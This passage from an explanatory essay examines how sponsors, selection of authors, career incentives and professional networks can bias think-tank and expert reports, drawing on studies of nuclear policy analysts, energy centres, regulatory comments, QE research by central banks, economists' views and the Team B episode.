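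Self-censorship was much more common. All but one or two of the nine analysts admitted to it, and all nine thought it was a problem for the field. One said they avoided topics "all the time" because donors or managers would dislike them. Another said that no one would propose work that conflicted with the funder's interests or worldview.

One analyst argued that having many donors forced authors to water down their reports until nobody could object, while another thought it gave authors more freedom. A third worked at a think tank with close ties to its main funder but felt fairly secure, because the funder could not easily withdraw the money.

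Grant managers described the same pressure. One, at a defence contractor, said the company hoped recipients would think twice before writing anything against its interests, and that he or she had little interest in the research itself. A former grant manager at a foreign ministry said its main deterrent was the power to refuse future funding. These remarks are more persuasive than the analysts' complaints, since the managers had nothing obvious to gain by making them. They show what some donors were trying to do, but not whether it worked. The analysts and managers may also have been talking about different grants.

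Interviews with nine analysts cannot show how common any of this is, and Egeland and Pelopidas state that their sample was not meant to be representative. They found some of the analysts by asking interviewees to suggest others, and people who have fallen out with a funder may know others who have. Because the interviews were anonymous, outsiders cannot ask the director who cancelled the project for his or her version. Egeland and Pelopidas also say in Inkstick, a foreign policy magazine, that their research programme refuses money from nuclear weapons stakeholders. This policy removes the conflict of interest they write about, but it also means that they had taken a side on whether such money is acceptable.

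The study provides evidence of two kinds of influence. The analysts who avoided topics kept their opinions but changed what they published. Egeland and Pelopidas consider it more important that funders help decide which analysts and institutions have the money to publish, so someone who defends nuclear deterrence may sincerely believe every word. Brett Heinz, who has studied the Center for a New American Security, similarly argues in Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* that an institution has little need for a censor if it employs only people who agree with the censor.

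Egeland and Pelopidas suggest that readers should perhaps treat think tanks that accept large donations from interested parties as public relations operations. That is a strong suggestion to base on 13 interviews. They acknowledge elsewhere that they have proved nothing definitively and that individual think tanks may do good work regardless of their funding.

### Natural gas and university energy centres

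Another approach is to analyse the reports themselves rather than what people say about their funders. *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* (Almond, Du and Papp, 2022) used software to score more than a million sentences. The reports came from 26 university centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *How Funding Sources Impact University Energy Center Attitudes Towards Natural Gas*. Reports from centres with fossil-fuel funding were more favourable to natural gas than to renewable energy, while those from centres less dependent on such funding were more favourable to renewables.

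The software, called VADER, scores a sentence by using a set of rules to combine the scores of its words, which are positive for words like "success" and "benefit" and negative for words like "crisis" and "damage". The researchers compared the scores of sentences that mentioned natural gas with those of sentences that mentioned other energy sources.

The centres that Almond et al. classed as fossil-funded include Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. In a rebuttal, *Comments on Almond et al* (2025), Jason Bordoff, who works there, and the Columbia economist Geoffrey Heal point out that VADER measures the tone of a whole sentence, not its attitude to gas. For example, a sentence about how happy everyone is to be rid of natural gas gets a very positive score.

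They re-examined the 1,556 extracts from their own centre that mentioned natural gas. VADER had rated 68% of them as positive. When they asked ChatGPT about the attitude to gas in each extract, it rated only 24% as positive and 65% as neutral. About a third of the extracts were not sentences, and VADER gave positive scores to almost 80% of these. The extract with the highest score of all jumbled text from two columns of a page, mixing Middle East politics with shipping and gas prices, and the second highest was a list of footnotes.

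This is a serious criticism of the scores, but the difference between the centres could still be real. Garbled text presumably turned up in every centre's reports. If it was equally common everywhere, it would mostly add noise, which makes a real difference harder to find. Bordoff and Heal report ChatGPT's ratings only for Columbia's sentences about gas. To find out whether the pattern disappears, they would also have needed ratings for the other centres and for the sentences about renewables.

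Their objection to the comparison is harder to answer, because the groups differ in what they study. The Columbia centre studies energy markets and geopolitics, including Russia's decision to cut gas exports to Europe. The less dependent group includes centres that focus mainly on climate change and sustainability, such as one at Johns Hopkins University. A second comparison group consisted of the American Council on Renewable Energy, the Environmental Defense Fund and the United Nations' climate science panel. An author writing about gas as a source of emissions will use different words from one writing about a country that is short of it, whoever funds them. Harvard's Belfer Center covers topics closer to Columbia's, but Almond and his colleagues left it out of the comparison group.

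Bordoff and Heal also identify results that do not fit the explanation that funders bought favourable language. The fossil-funded centres were less favourable to oil than the less dependent centres were, even though most oil and gas companies that support such centres earn far more from oil than from gas. The less dependent centres also used more positive language about gas than about wind.

The critics have a stake in the dispute, since the study cast doubt on the centre where Bordoff works. In a note published with the responses by Bordoff and Heal, the centre states that gifts to it are for general use, so it can decide how to spend them. That answers a charge that donors buy particular reports, but it would not stop staff from thinking about future gifts.

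The study cannot show whether donors change a centre's views or choose centres that already study gas or view it favourably, because it compares different centres rather than following the same one before and after a donation. Almond et al. acknowledge that they have no causal evidence, as Bordoff and Heal note in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al* (2025).

### What non-profits write after a donation

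A study of American regulation comes closer to answering the question, because it follows the same organisations over time. When a federal agency wants to make a rule, it usually publishes a proposal and gives the public 30 to 60 days to comment. It must consider the comments, and it discusses them when it publishes the final rule. Companies, charities, advocacy groups and research organisations all comment. A regulator may trust the other groups more than companies because they seem to have nothing to gain.

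Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, collected comments from 2003 to 2016 and matched them with tax records of donations by large companies' foundations. They first asked whether a non-profit was more likely to comment on the same rule as a company that had given it money in that year or the year before. For any given company and non-profit, this was rare, happening in 0.175% of cases. The size of the increase after a donation depends heavily on what the calculation holds constant:

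| What the comparison holds constant | Increase after a recent donation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The year | 1.17 |
| The year, the company and the non-profit | 0.73 |
| The year and the particular pair | 0.13 |
| The pair, and how active each side was that year | 0.08 |

The first row compares all pairs with one another. Drug companies tend to fund health charities, and both tend to comment on health rules, so much of that association would exist even if the money had no influence. The third row compares each pair only with itself in other years, and almost nine-tenths of the association disappears. The remaining association is still a 76% increase on the baseline of 0.175%, or 46% in the strictest version.

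Some of the remaining nine-tenths of the association may reflect donors' influence rather than selection. Comparing a pair with itself also removes the influence of a donor who gives every year, because there are no years without a donation to compare. The smaller figure therefore measures only what happens when donations start or stop.

In the strictest version of the analysis, a donation made the year after the comments had no association with them. This helps to rule out the explanation that the two organisations merely had similar interests in that period, because donations just before and just after the comments should then look much the same.

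Bertrand and colleagues next compared the wording of the comments, using a method that gives more weight to unusual words. After a recent donation, a non-profit's comment was more similar to the company's by 4.7% of a standard deviation. When they compared each pair of company and non-profit only with itself, the figure was 6.1%, but the 95% interval runs from about −1% to 13%, so the true figure could be zero. A comparison within the same agency and the same types of company and non-profit gave 3.2%, with similar uncertainty.

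Similar words can carry opposite messages, so the researchers also measured how negative each comment was. Donations had no consistent relationship with whether the donor's and grantee's comments matched in tone. The researchers took this as evidence that grantees were not using the donor's vocabulary to argue against it, but it also gives no sign that grantees moved towards the donor's tone after a gift. The evidence that donations affect whether a non-profit comments is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they affect its position.

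Regulators seemed to pay more attention to companies whose grantees had also commented. The agency's published discussion was 16% of a standard deviation closer to these companies' comments than to those of other companies that commented on the same rule. Agencies that usually name commenters cited these companies about 33% more often. Both results measure attention, and neither shows that the agency changed the rule.

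Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations: non-profits may change their comments in return for money, or a company that sees a rule coming may fund groups that already agree with it, which can then afford to comment. They doubt that companies can target their gifts so precisely, but accept that their data do not rule out the second explanation. They argue that such funding could still mislead a regulator who does not know about it, because the regulator would hear more from the donor's allies than from equally sincere opponents with no sponsor.

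Bank of America's gift of $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute in 2010 shows how hard it is to tell whether a donation influenced a group's position. The institute promotes access to housing and credit for poor families and minorities. The following year, both argued that a proposed mortgage rule would shut out some borrowers. The bank criticised one of the rule's provisions, and Greenlining objected to a required down payment of 20%. Given its aims, Greenlining had good reason to oppose that requirement without the bank's encouragement, and the researchers say that they are not alleging deception.

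Other cases suggest more strongly that money influenced the recipient's position. The Florida branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014 the branch sent a state commission comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying materials, and its director later said that it had to support the utilities' position if it wanted the money. In Cleveland, a church leader raised concerns about an electricity company's plan, and members of the congregation marched against it. The company's foundation then gave the church $100,000, and in the same year the leader was the first to sign a letter supporting the plan.

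There is equally direct evidence that sponsors select experts who already agree with them. In a leaked document from 1994, the Mobil Foundation, the oil company's charitable arm, listed the benefits Mobil could expect from each grant. It proposed giving $15,000 to a marine research station in Bermuda, noting that one scientist's findings were "generally quite supportive of oil industry activities" and might influence regulation. Nothing in the entry suggests that Mobil expected him to change his findings.

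These cases became public because they were striking, so they cannot show which process is more common. Most of the non-profits that Bertrand and colleagues studied are not think tanks. When the researchers looked separately at research and policy organisations, they found that these commented on rules more often than other non-profits, but that donations made less difference to whether they commented. The result was only marginally significant, and it concerns whether the organisations commented, not what they wrote.

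## By what steps does money reach a conclusion?

A sponsor can influence a report at every step between commissioning it and announcing it, often without telling the author what to conclude. Suppose an electric scooter rental company wants permission to operate in a city and pays a think tank to write about scooters.

### From commission to press release

The company first chooses a question. "How many car journeys do scooters replace?" will probably get a more welcome answer than "How many riders end up in hospital?", although both are sensible. The company also chooses the authors, either directly or by picking a think tank whose staff it knows. A transport economist and a trauma surgeon could each write an honest report on scooters and give the city rather different advice.

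The authors then need data, and the company has records of every journey. It could hand over all of them, only those from cities where scooters have done well, or a set of totals that nobody outside the company can check. Authors who expect to need the data again have a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Researchers might estimate how many car journeys scooters replace by asking riders how they would otherwise have travelled, or by measuring traffic before and after the scooters arrived. If surveys tend to give higher figures, a scooter company will prefer researchers who use surveys. It doesn't have to propose the method, because many researchers chose theirs long before the company contacted them.

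Once there is a draft, the company may ask to comment on it. It might want "scooters replaced few car journeys" to become "scooters replaced up to 40% of car journeys in some districts", and both sentences could be true. Authors can refuse, and the Atlantic Council's report on Iran kept its main argument because its author did. Other authors soften the text before anyone asks, as nuclear policy analysts admitted in interviews.

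The contract may also let the company decide whether the report appears. If it does, the company can pay to promote it. In 1954 a research committee set up by American tobacco companies sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers, according to *How to Beat Science and Influence People*. The pamphlet emphasised research that suited the industry and cast doubt on the rest.

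A sponsor does not need to act at every step, because choosing a sympathetic author may make the later ones unnecessary.

### Selecting the authors

Suppose 1,000 transport researchers have each estimated the share of scooter journeys that replace a car journey. Their estimates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The company funds only the 300 researchers with the highest estimates, and each writes exactly what they already believed.

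The calculation is easier in standard deviations from the mean, written as z:

1. Find the cutoff. On a bell curve, 30% of values lie above z = 0.524, which here means an estimate of about 35%.
2. Find the height of the curve at the cutoff. The formula is e^(−z²/2) / √(2π), which gives 0.348.
3. Divide the height by the share of researchers funded: 0.348 / 0.30 = 1.16.

The last step works because, for this curve, the sum of all values above a cutoff, each weighted by how common it is, equals the curve's height at the cutoff. Dividing that sum by the share of researchers above the cutoff gives their average value.

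The funded reports therefore give an average estimate of about 42%, which is 1.16 standard deviations above the field's mean. Roughly 88% of the researchers would consider that too high. The 700 without funding average about 25%, so the two groups differ by nearly 17 percentage points, even though nobody changed their mind.

How much this misleads the city depends on how much more the money leads people to publish. If all 1,000 researchers wrote one report each, the average would still be 30%. If the funded researchers wrote three reports for every one by the others, the average would be about 34%.

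The example also assumes that the company knows what each researcher thinks. If it guesses from past articles, and its guesses correlate at 0.5 with the researchers' real estimates, the shift halves to 0.58 standard deviations. If it has perfect knowledge and funds only the top 10%, the shift rises to 1.75 standard deviations.

Yet the company could get the same result without knowing anyone's views, by commissioning reports from five researchers picked at random and publishing only the most favourable. The highest of five random draws from a bell curve also averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

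### How funding can change a whole field

In the scooter example, the researchers' opinions do not change. Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that selection can also change a field's opinions over time. Their historical case concerns drugs for arrhythmias, the irregular heartbeats that set off most heart attacks.

The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed in 1979 that suppressing arrhythmias might prevent heart attacks. He also warned that the drugs sometimes made arrhythmias worse. His group judged a drug by whether patients survived, which took years to establish. The researchers Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drug made the heartbeat more regular, which took days or weeks and cost far less.

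Drug companies chose to work with Morganroth and Winkle. The companies organised a conference on how the FDA should evaluate the drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. Researchers with other views attended but did not get to present them. After Winkle identified potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who stayed favourable to the drugs kept their funding, published prolifically, and went on to write textbooks and sit on FDA panels. Their way of measuring success became the default, even for researchers without industry money.

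In 1989 a randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth had recommended the same methods before he worked with industry, so Holman and Bruner conclude that the companies hired him for his views and did not change them. That seems right about Morganroth. But other researchers could see what had happened to Winkle, and some may have kept their doubts to themselves. The history alone doesn't show how much of the apparent agreement came from companies choosing researchers who already shared their views and how much came from researchers staying quiet out of caution.

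Holman and Bruner therefore built a simulation in which funding cannot affect anyone's judgement. Twenty researchers try to find out whether a drug is better than no treatment. The drug is worse, since patients do well 45% of the time with it and 50% without it.

1. Each researcher has a method that may flatter one option or the other. One method might make the drug appear to work in 52% of patients, and another in 41%.
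2. In each round, every researcher tests whichever option he or she currently thinks is better, usually on 50 to 100 patients. They all then update their beliefs from their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.
3. A company funds anyone whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin. The money pays for extra patients and changes nothing else.
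4. Now and then a researcher leaves. A newcomer arrives with random beliefs and copies the method of someone already there, with the busiest researchers the most likely models.

Suppose every researcher tests 75 patients a round. Each then has about a 5% chance of training the next newcomer. If the company pays one of them to test 100 more, her chance rises to about 11%. Her colleagues also give her results more weight because she has more of them.

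Company funding made the simulated community less likely to settle on the right answer, and more funding reduced the likelihood further. Communities whose researchers used very different methods often reached the wrong answer even without funding, so the company was making an existing problem worse. When no researcher's method was biased, the company had no biased researchers to select, and the effect disappeared.

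Holman and Bruner then added a public funder that supported the most productive researchers. This made the community less accurate, because the company's money had helped the researchers it favoured look productive. The public funder improved accuracy only when it ignored work the company had paid for.

These results depend on the assumptions that productive researchers train more newcomers, that nobody switches to a better method in mid-career, and that only one company provides funding. The researchers are also assumed to take one another's results at face value, which is doubtful, since Lown's group knew that its rivals used a different measure and did not rely on it. The simulated community also never runs anything like the 1989 trial, which showed everyone which measure was misleading. The model shows that selection can bias a field of honest researchers, but not how often it does.

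### Misleading policymakers with genuine results

Bruner also worked with James Weatherall and Cailin O'Connor on the model in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*. In this model, the company leaves the scientists alone and tries to influence only what policymakers hear. Both models adapt the same earlier simulation by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, so neither independently confirms the other.

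An old treatment works 50% of the time. A new one works 55% of the time, but people know only that its rate is either 55% or 45%. Scientists who favour the new treatment test it and share their results. Policymakers do no research, start out sceptical, and hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and, without faking any, sends the policymakers only those in which the new treatment did worse than the old one.

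Everyone updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. With these two possible rates, the rule amounts to adding a point to the new treatment's score for each success and subtracting one for each failure. An average study of ten patients has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, for a score of +1. But about 26% of such studies will have fewer than five successes by chance, and these score about −3 on average. If 20 scientists run one study each, about five studies will have negative scores, which add up to about −16.

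A policymaker who hears directly from 10 of the 20 scientists gets about +10 from them and −16 from the propagandist. If she starts the round 25% confident that the new treatment is better, she ends it about 9% confident. A colleague who also starts at 25% but hears from all 20 scientists gets +20 and −16, and ends about 43% confident. The scientists share their results with one another and usually converge on the truth.

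Part of the propagandist's power comes from repetition, because the first policymaker hears some of the bad results twice. If she counted each study only once, her score would be about +2 instead of −6. When Weatherall and his co-authors removed the repeats from their simulations, the propagandist had less influence, especially on policymakers who heard from many scientists, but the general pattern remained.

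Larger studies are a better defence. With 100 patients in each study, only about 13% would point the wrong way, and with 1,000 patients fewer than one in a thousand would. Adding more scientists can backfire if policymakers still hear from only a few of them, because the extra studies mainly give the propagandist more results that are wrong by chance to choose from. A long scientific debate can help the propagandist for the same reason.

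In another version, the propagandist runs studies and publishes only the unfavourable ones. Small studies work best for this. With 1,000 patients, a company could run one large study, which would almost certainly show that the new treatment is better. Or it could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the 450 or so failures. Weatherall and his co-authors think that passing on other people's results is often more effective, and that it is also cheaper and harder to detect.

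Expert report writers also have to choose which studies to pass on, and their selection can mislead even when nobody intends it. In a further simulation, a journalist tried to be fair by always reporting one result from each side. Policymakers still learned the truth, but never faster than if the journalist had picked results at random, and often much more slowly. A report that gives equal space to both sides could have the same effect when the evidence favors one of them.

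The weakest assumption in the model is that policymakers treat the propagandist's results as a fair sample. A policymaker who knew that the propagandist passed on only failures would give each one less weight. Weatherall and his co-authors suggest that policymakers might adjust for this, though they warn that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a group permanently divided. They also left out the runs in which the scientists themselves reached the wrong answer, at most about 10% of the total, so their results apply only to cases where the scientists got it right.

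### Trying to be fair

The scientists in both models are unaffected by who pays them. Real authors may find it harder to stay unaffected, even if they try to be fair.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, assigned 98 business students to opposite sides of an imaginary lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after an accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence and predicted how much a judge had awarded after reading the same material. An accurate guess earned them money or marks towards their grade, so they had a reason to be impartial. Yet the students on the motorcyclist's side predicted about $21,800 more, on average, than those on the driver's side, in a case where the judge had awarded $30,560.

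That was the result for 26 of the 49 pairs. The others first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, and the gap between their predictions shrank to about $4,700, a difference that could have been due to chance. Only 4% of them failed to settle, compared with 35% of the first 26 pairs. In the instructions, the researchers had told them that people tend to overlook such weaknesses and are then unpleasantly surprised by the judge's decision, so some may have adjusted their predictions to suit the researchers. But a warning alone does not seem to be enough. When the researchers told people about the bias in earlier work, it stayed as large as before. Those people expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

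Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of the evidence. If they are right, people can read every page honestly and still give too much weight to the pages that favor their own side. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated one of the group's earlier experiments on the bias and got largely similar results.

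Stark and Milyavsky studied 468 American law students, who played people with a direct stake in a lawsuit. Report authors usually work for someone else, but Stark and Milyavsky note that earlier research had found self-serving judgements among lawyers and law students acting for a client.

Auditors are a closer comparison, because their job is to give an impartial opinion on the accounts of the company that pays them. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors five difficult cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The gap was statistically significant, but not strongly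 so (p = 0.037). The auditors' own valuations leaned the same way, but that difference could have been due to chance. More experienced auditors did no better, and neither did those who worked out their own figures before seeing the company's.

This experiment had no neutral group, so the investor's auditors may have been too strict, rather than the company's too lenient. The next experiment had a benchmark, a panel of accounting and finance professors who valued a fictional company at $14 million. Members of the public played the company's buyer or seller, or an agent advising one of them. After reporting to their clients, the agents gave the researchers a private valuation and earned a $3 bonus if it was close to the panel's. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

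The agents knew that their role had affected them but underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, when those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

Moore and colleagues expected agents to be more biased when their pay depended on the client's success, but found no significant difference between those agents and others on a flat fee. In a third experiment, all the agents received a flat fee, and some spent a few minutes getting to know their clients while others never met them. Meeting the client made no significant difference either, although agents who never did seemed somewhat less biased. With only about 19 agents in each group, the experiments could easily have missed a real effect of pay or acquaintance. They do show that a flat fee does not reliably prevent bias. A think tank may truthfully say that its authors earn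 the same whatever they conclude, but those authors may still see the question from the client's side.

### What pulls the other way

Authors also have reasons to resist a sponsor. A researcher with a reputation for shading conclusions will find it harder to get readers and jobs, and a think tank that nobody trusts is not much use to its donors. Concern for reputation should restrain authors most where events soon prove a report right or wrong, as with a forecast of next year's traffic. Moore and colleagues doubt that it is enough to restrain auditors, who know their clients personally but have never met most of the investors relying on them. Punishment is also unlikely and slow to come, and an author who does not notice a bias cannot correct it, however much they fear the consequences.

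The auditors in the first experiment had unusually good reason to worry about their reputations. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, which the Supreme Court later overturned. They had also just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". This may explain why they rejected most of the accounts they saw, but the gap between the two groups remained.

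Competing sponsors can offset one another. If a taxi association funded the 30% of researchers least favourable to scooters, its reports would average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and a city that read both sets equally would get the right average. But the 40% of researchers in the middle would have no sponsor, so the field would look more divided than it is. The balance also depends on equal spending, and on many policy questions one side is well funded while the other has hardly any money. If the scooter company paid for three reports for every one from the taxi association, the average would be 0.58 standard deviations too high.

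Peer reviewers can catch mistakes and make authors tone down claims that go beyond the evidence, but they cannot see reports that a sponsor decided not to publish, and they may have learned the same methods as the author. In the passive-smoking reviews, whether a review had been peer reviewed did not predict its conclusion. The researchers who tested heart drugs for industry held respectable scientific positions, and a reviewer would have had no obvious reason to reject their papers. Still, scientists eventually corrected the mistake, and many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed it.

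Some sponsors want the right answer. A scooter company that pays for a forecast of demand will lose money if the forecast is too high, because it will buy scooters that nobody rents. The same company may want something different from a report meant for the city council. Tobacco companies' own research had linked smoking to disease before they began their public campaign to cast doubt on the link.

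## How do personal and career ties shape what experts conclude?

Experts can lean towards a conclusion even when nobody with a stake in it pays them. Suppose a city commissions its own report on electric scooters and bars anyone who has taken money from a rental company. An official asks a professor she knows to chair the panel, and he invites four researchers he trusts. Two are former students whom he taught to rely on surveys of riders. All five go to the same conference, where they have heard about three cities where scooters did well but not about a fourth where they failed. One hopes for a job in the city's transport department, which already favours scooters. Another has doubts but does not want to embarrass the old friend who designed the city's scooter trial.

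None of the five would have anything to declare on a form asking about grants and shareholdings. Their network ties could still make the report too favourable to scooters, or they may be the five people who know most about the subject and have met because the field is small.

### Epistemic communities

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a close group of experts whom governments consult for their knowledge. Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a special issue of the journal *International Organization* defines it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim for their work.

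Haas thought such networks mattered most when governments were unsure what to do. Ministers negotiating over a polluted sea may not know whether their own factories or a neighbour's are doing the damage, and so what to ask for. Experts who agree on how the pollution spreads can tell them where it comes from, propose rules and suggest possible compromises. Close ties among the experts help because people with the same standards can check one another's work quickly, and governments cooperate more easily if their advisers already agree.

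People with the same training may also miss the same mistake. Haas wanted to explain how experts gain influence, not whether they are right. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) found that most later research had focused narrowly on groups of scientists, usually through single case studies. A case study can show how one network persuaded governments, but not how often close-knit experts give good advice.

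### Central bankers and their careers

Hopes of promotion are easier to study than loyalty, because job titles are often public. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought huge amounts of bonds to lower long-term interest rates and revive the economy, which is called quantitative easing (QE). The banks' own economists then studied whether it had worked. The bank is these economists' sponsor because it pays their salaries, but they also have managers to please and careers to think about.

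Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021), in *Fifty shades of QE*, collected 54 studies of QE and similar policies in the United States, Britain and the euro area. They compared studies that had at least one central bank author with the rest:

| | With a central bank author | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average peak effect on output | 1.75% | 1.00% |
| Average peak effect on prices | 1.79% | 0.54% |
| Share finding a statistically significant effect on output | 100% | 50% |
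| Share finding a statistically significant effect on prices | 89% | 75% |

The estimated peak effect on output was 0.72 percentage points higher in papers written entirely by central bankers than in papers written entirely by academics (p = 0.085), after controlling for the country studied and the number and experience of the authors. For prices, the gap was 1.28 points (p = 0.011).

Fabo and his co-authors then tracked the careers of the central bankers. They found 33 cases, involving 27 people, in which an author stayed in central banking and had a career update within five years of the paper. Nineteen were promotions, four were demotions and ten left rank unchanged. An estimated effect on output that was one standard deviation larger was associated with a career outcome 0.59 steps better on a six-step scale, or about half the distance from Economist to Senior Economist.

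That is a small sample, and the result depends on which authors it includes. When the team added authors with no recorded update, the association was no longer significant, which the team attributed partly to out-of-date CVs. Larger estimates of the effect on prices were not associated with better careers. Someone devoted to the bank might also work harder and be promoted for that reason.

The leaders of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, publicly opposed quantitative easing (QE). On average, Bundesbank researchers' estimates of QE's peak effect on output were 0.88 percentage points lower than academics' estimates, while those from other euro-area central banks were 0.44 points higher than academics'. This pattern would fit economists following their managers' views, but only two Bundesbank papers estimated the effect on output.

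Central bank managers have the opportunity to influence research. Of 24 central banks that answered a survey, nine said management reviewed every paper before release, and 16 said the head of research had to approve every one. Fabo and his co-authors note that many research directors see their job as helping staff write better papers. They also accept that economists who believe in government intervention may prefer to work at central banks, which would produce the same gap in estimates without any pressure. They don't claim to know whose estimates are closer to the truth.

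Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, object that a few very large estimates account for much of the gap. The original analysis squared each estimate's distance from the fitted line, which gives extreme estimates a lot of influence. With one of the methods Weale and Wieladek used to limit this influence, the gap in the peak effect on output, for bond purchases worth 1% of GDP, fell from 0.16 to 0.06 percentage points and was no longer significant. They still found that central bankers described their results more favourably. They also call the career finding robust, although their published tables cover only output and inflation.

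In their reply, Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2023) defend the large estimates as the work of credible authors, often published in good journals. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, relied on one of these studies in a speech about how much the bond purchases had helped. When the team compared low, middling and high estimates separately, the central bankers' estimates were higher in each group, but mostly not significantly.

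Both sides may be right. The typical central bank paper may differ little from the typical academic one, but policymakers may still hear an optimistic account because they quote the famous papers with the largest effects, and those papers are not necessarily accurate.

The critics and the original team both have ties to central banks. Weale sat on the Bank of England committee that sets interest rates, and the sample includes a paper he and Wieladek published while working at the bank. Three of the reply's four authors also held central bank posts. Their finding is somewhat more credible because it is awkward for their employers.

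### Economists and their co-authors

Researchers mostly choose their own co-authors. Since 2011 the University of Chicago has regularly polled a panel of prominent economists at seven leading American departments about policy. Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016) analysed the answers of 47 panel members in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*.

The panelists often agreed, and on 30% of the questions nobody took the side opposite the most common answer. But many of their disagreements followed a single spectrum, from trust in markets to support for government intervention. For example, panelists who wanted a higher minimum wage were also more likely to think the 2009 economic stimulus had been worth its cost. This spectrum accounted for only 10% to 12% of the variation in answers, but the researchers never got a pattern as strong when they shuffled the answers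 at random 1,000 times.

In a study of 47 economists, those working at Chicago, Stanford and Yale were more favourable to markets, on average, than those at Harvard, MIT, Princeton and Berkeley. Where they had trained made no detectable difference. The pattern seems better explained by departments hiring people who already agree with them, or by colleagues influencing one another, than by students keeping their teachers' opinions for life. With so few economists, though, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of training.

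The researchers also compared all 1,081 pairs of economists. Pairs who shared more co-authors had more similar views, even after allowing for political affiliation, department and field. For each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of co-authors a pair had in common, the model predicts that their views would be about 0.4 points closer on the opinion scale. Pairs with ties to opposing political parties were about 1.1 points further apart.

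This is fairly weak evidence. The factors together explained only about 11% of the differences between pairs, and the link with shared co-authors became statistically significant only after the researchers allowed for how often each economist wrote with others on the panel. Van Gunten and his co-authors suspect that economists choose collaborators who agree with them and that working together may then reinforce the agreement. Their data come from a single period, so they could not separate these two effects.

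### When many reports come from one circle

In *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change*, Farrell (2015) studied a network of 4,556 people with ties to 164 organisations sceptical of climate change. He used software to analyse 40,785 texts the organisations produced between 1993 and 2013. Organisations with corporate funding were more likely to write texts meant to polarise the debate. The World Economic Forum (2015) reports that certain themes, including the claim that climate change is cyclical, also became more dominant among these organisations.

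Farrell (2016) then compared the network's texts with newspaper articles, presidential statements and speeches in Congress. Organisations with ties to major corporate donors had more power within the network, and their language was more similar to that of the press and politicians.

Farrell says corporate funding influences what the organisations write, but donors may instead have chosen organisations that already held those views. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, a later study, describes his finding as a correlation. Its attempt to link particular claims to particular donors had enough data for only 14 observations. Farrell's network also cannot show whether personal ties made anyone a sceptic, because he included only sceptical organisations. But it shows why counting reports can mislead. A reader who finds the same argument in ten reports may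 think ten groups reached it separately, when the same people and donors were involved in several.

Biology offers a rare chance to check whether tightly connected researchers are more often wrong. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) collected 51,292 published claims that a chemical raises or lowers a gene's activity, and compared them with the results of a separate programme that had tested many such effects by a standard method.

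Claims reported in one paper matched the programme's results 19% more often than chance would predict. For claims reported in several papers, the figure was 45.5% (interval 21.8% to 74.2%). However, claims were less likely to match the results if the papers behind them had overlapping authors and similar methods than if they came from separate teams using different methods. In a press release from eLife, the journal that published the study, Danchev called for policies that encourage "decentralised and non-repeated collaboration".

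This does not prove that close ties caused the errors. Outside laboratories may prefer to work on effects that show up under many conditions, and such effects would do better in any later test. The study is still unusually informative, because the test of each claim did not depend on the opinion of anyone in the network.

### Team B

The best-known case of a panel chosen for its outlook is Team B, a group of outside experts who assessed Soviet forces during the Cold War. The CIA led the writing of regular National Intelligence Estimates of those forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought these had underestimated Soviet progress in strategic weapons, according to a Senate committee's report, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then the director of central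 intelligence, agreed to an experiment in which government analysts would write their estimate as usual while Team B wrote its own from the same intelligence.

Team B had three panels, on missile accuracy, air defence and Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on objectives, which became famous. The minutes of its first meeting, the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), list Paul Wolfowitz and General Daniel Graham among those present. They also record that Pipes hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, a former senior defence official, who later joined.

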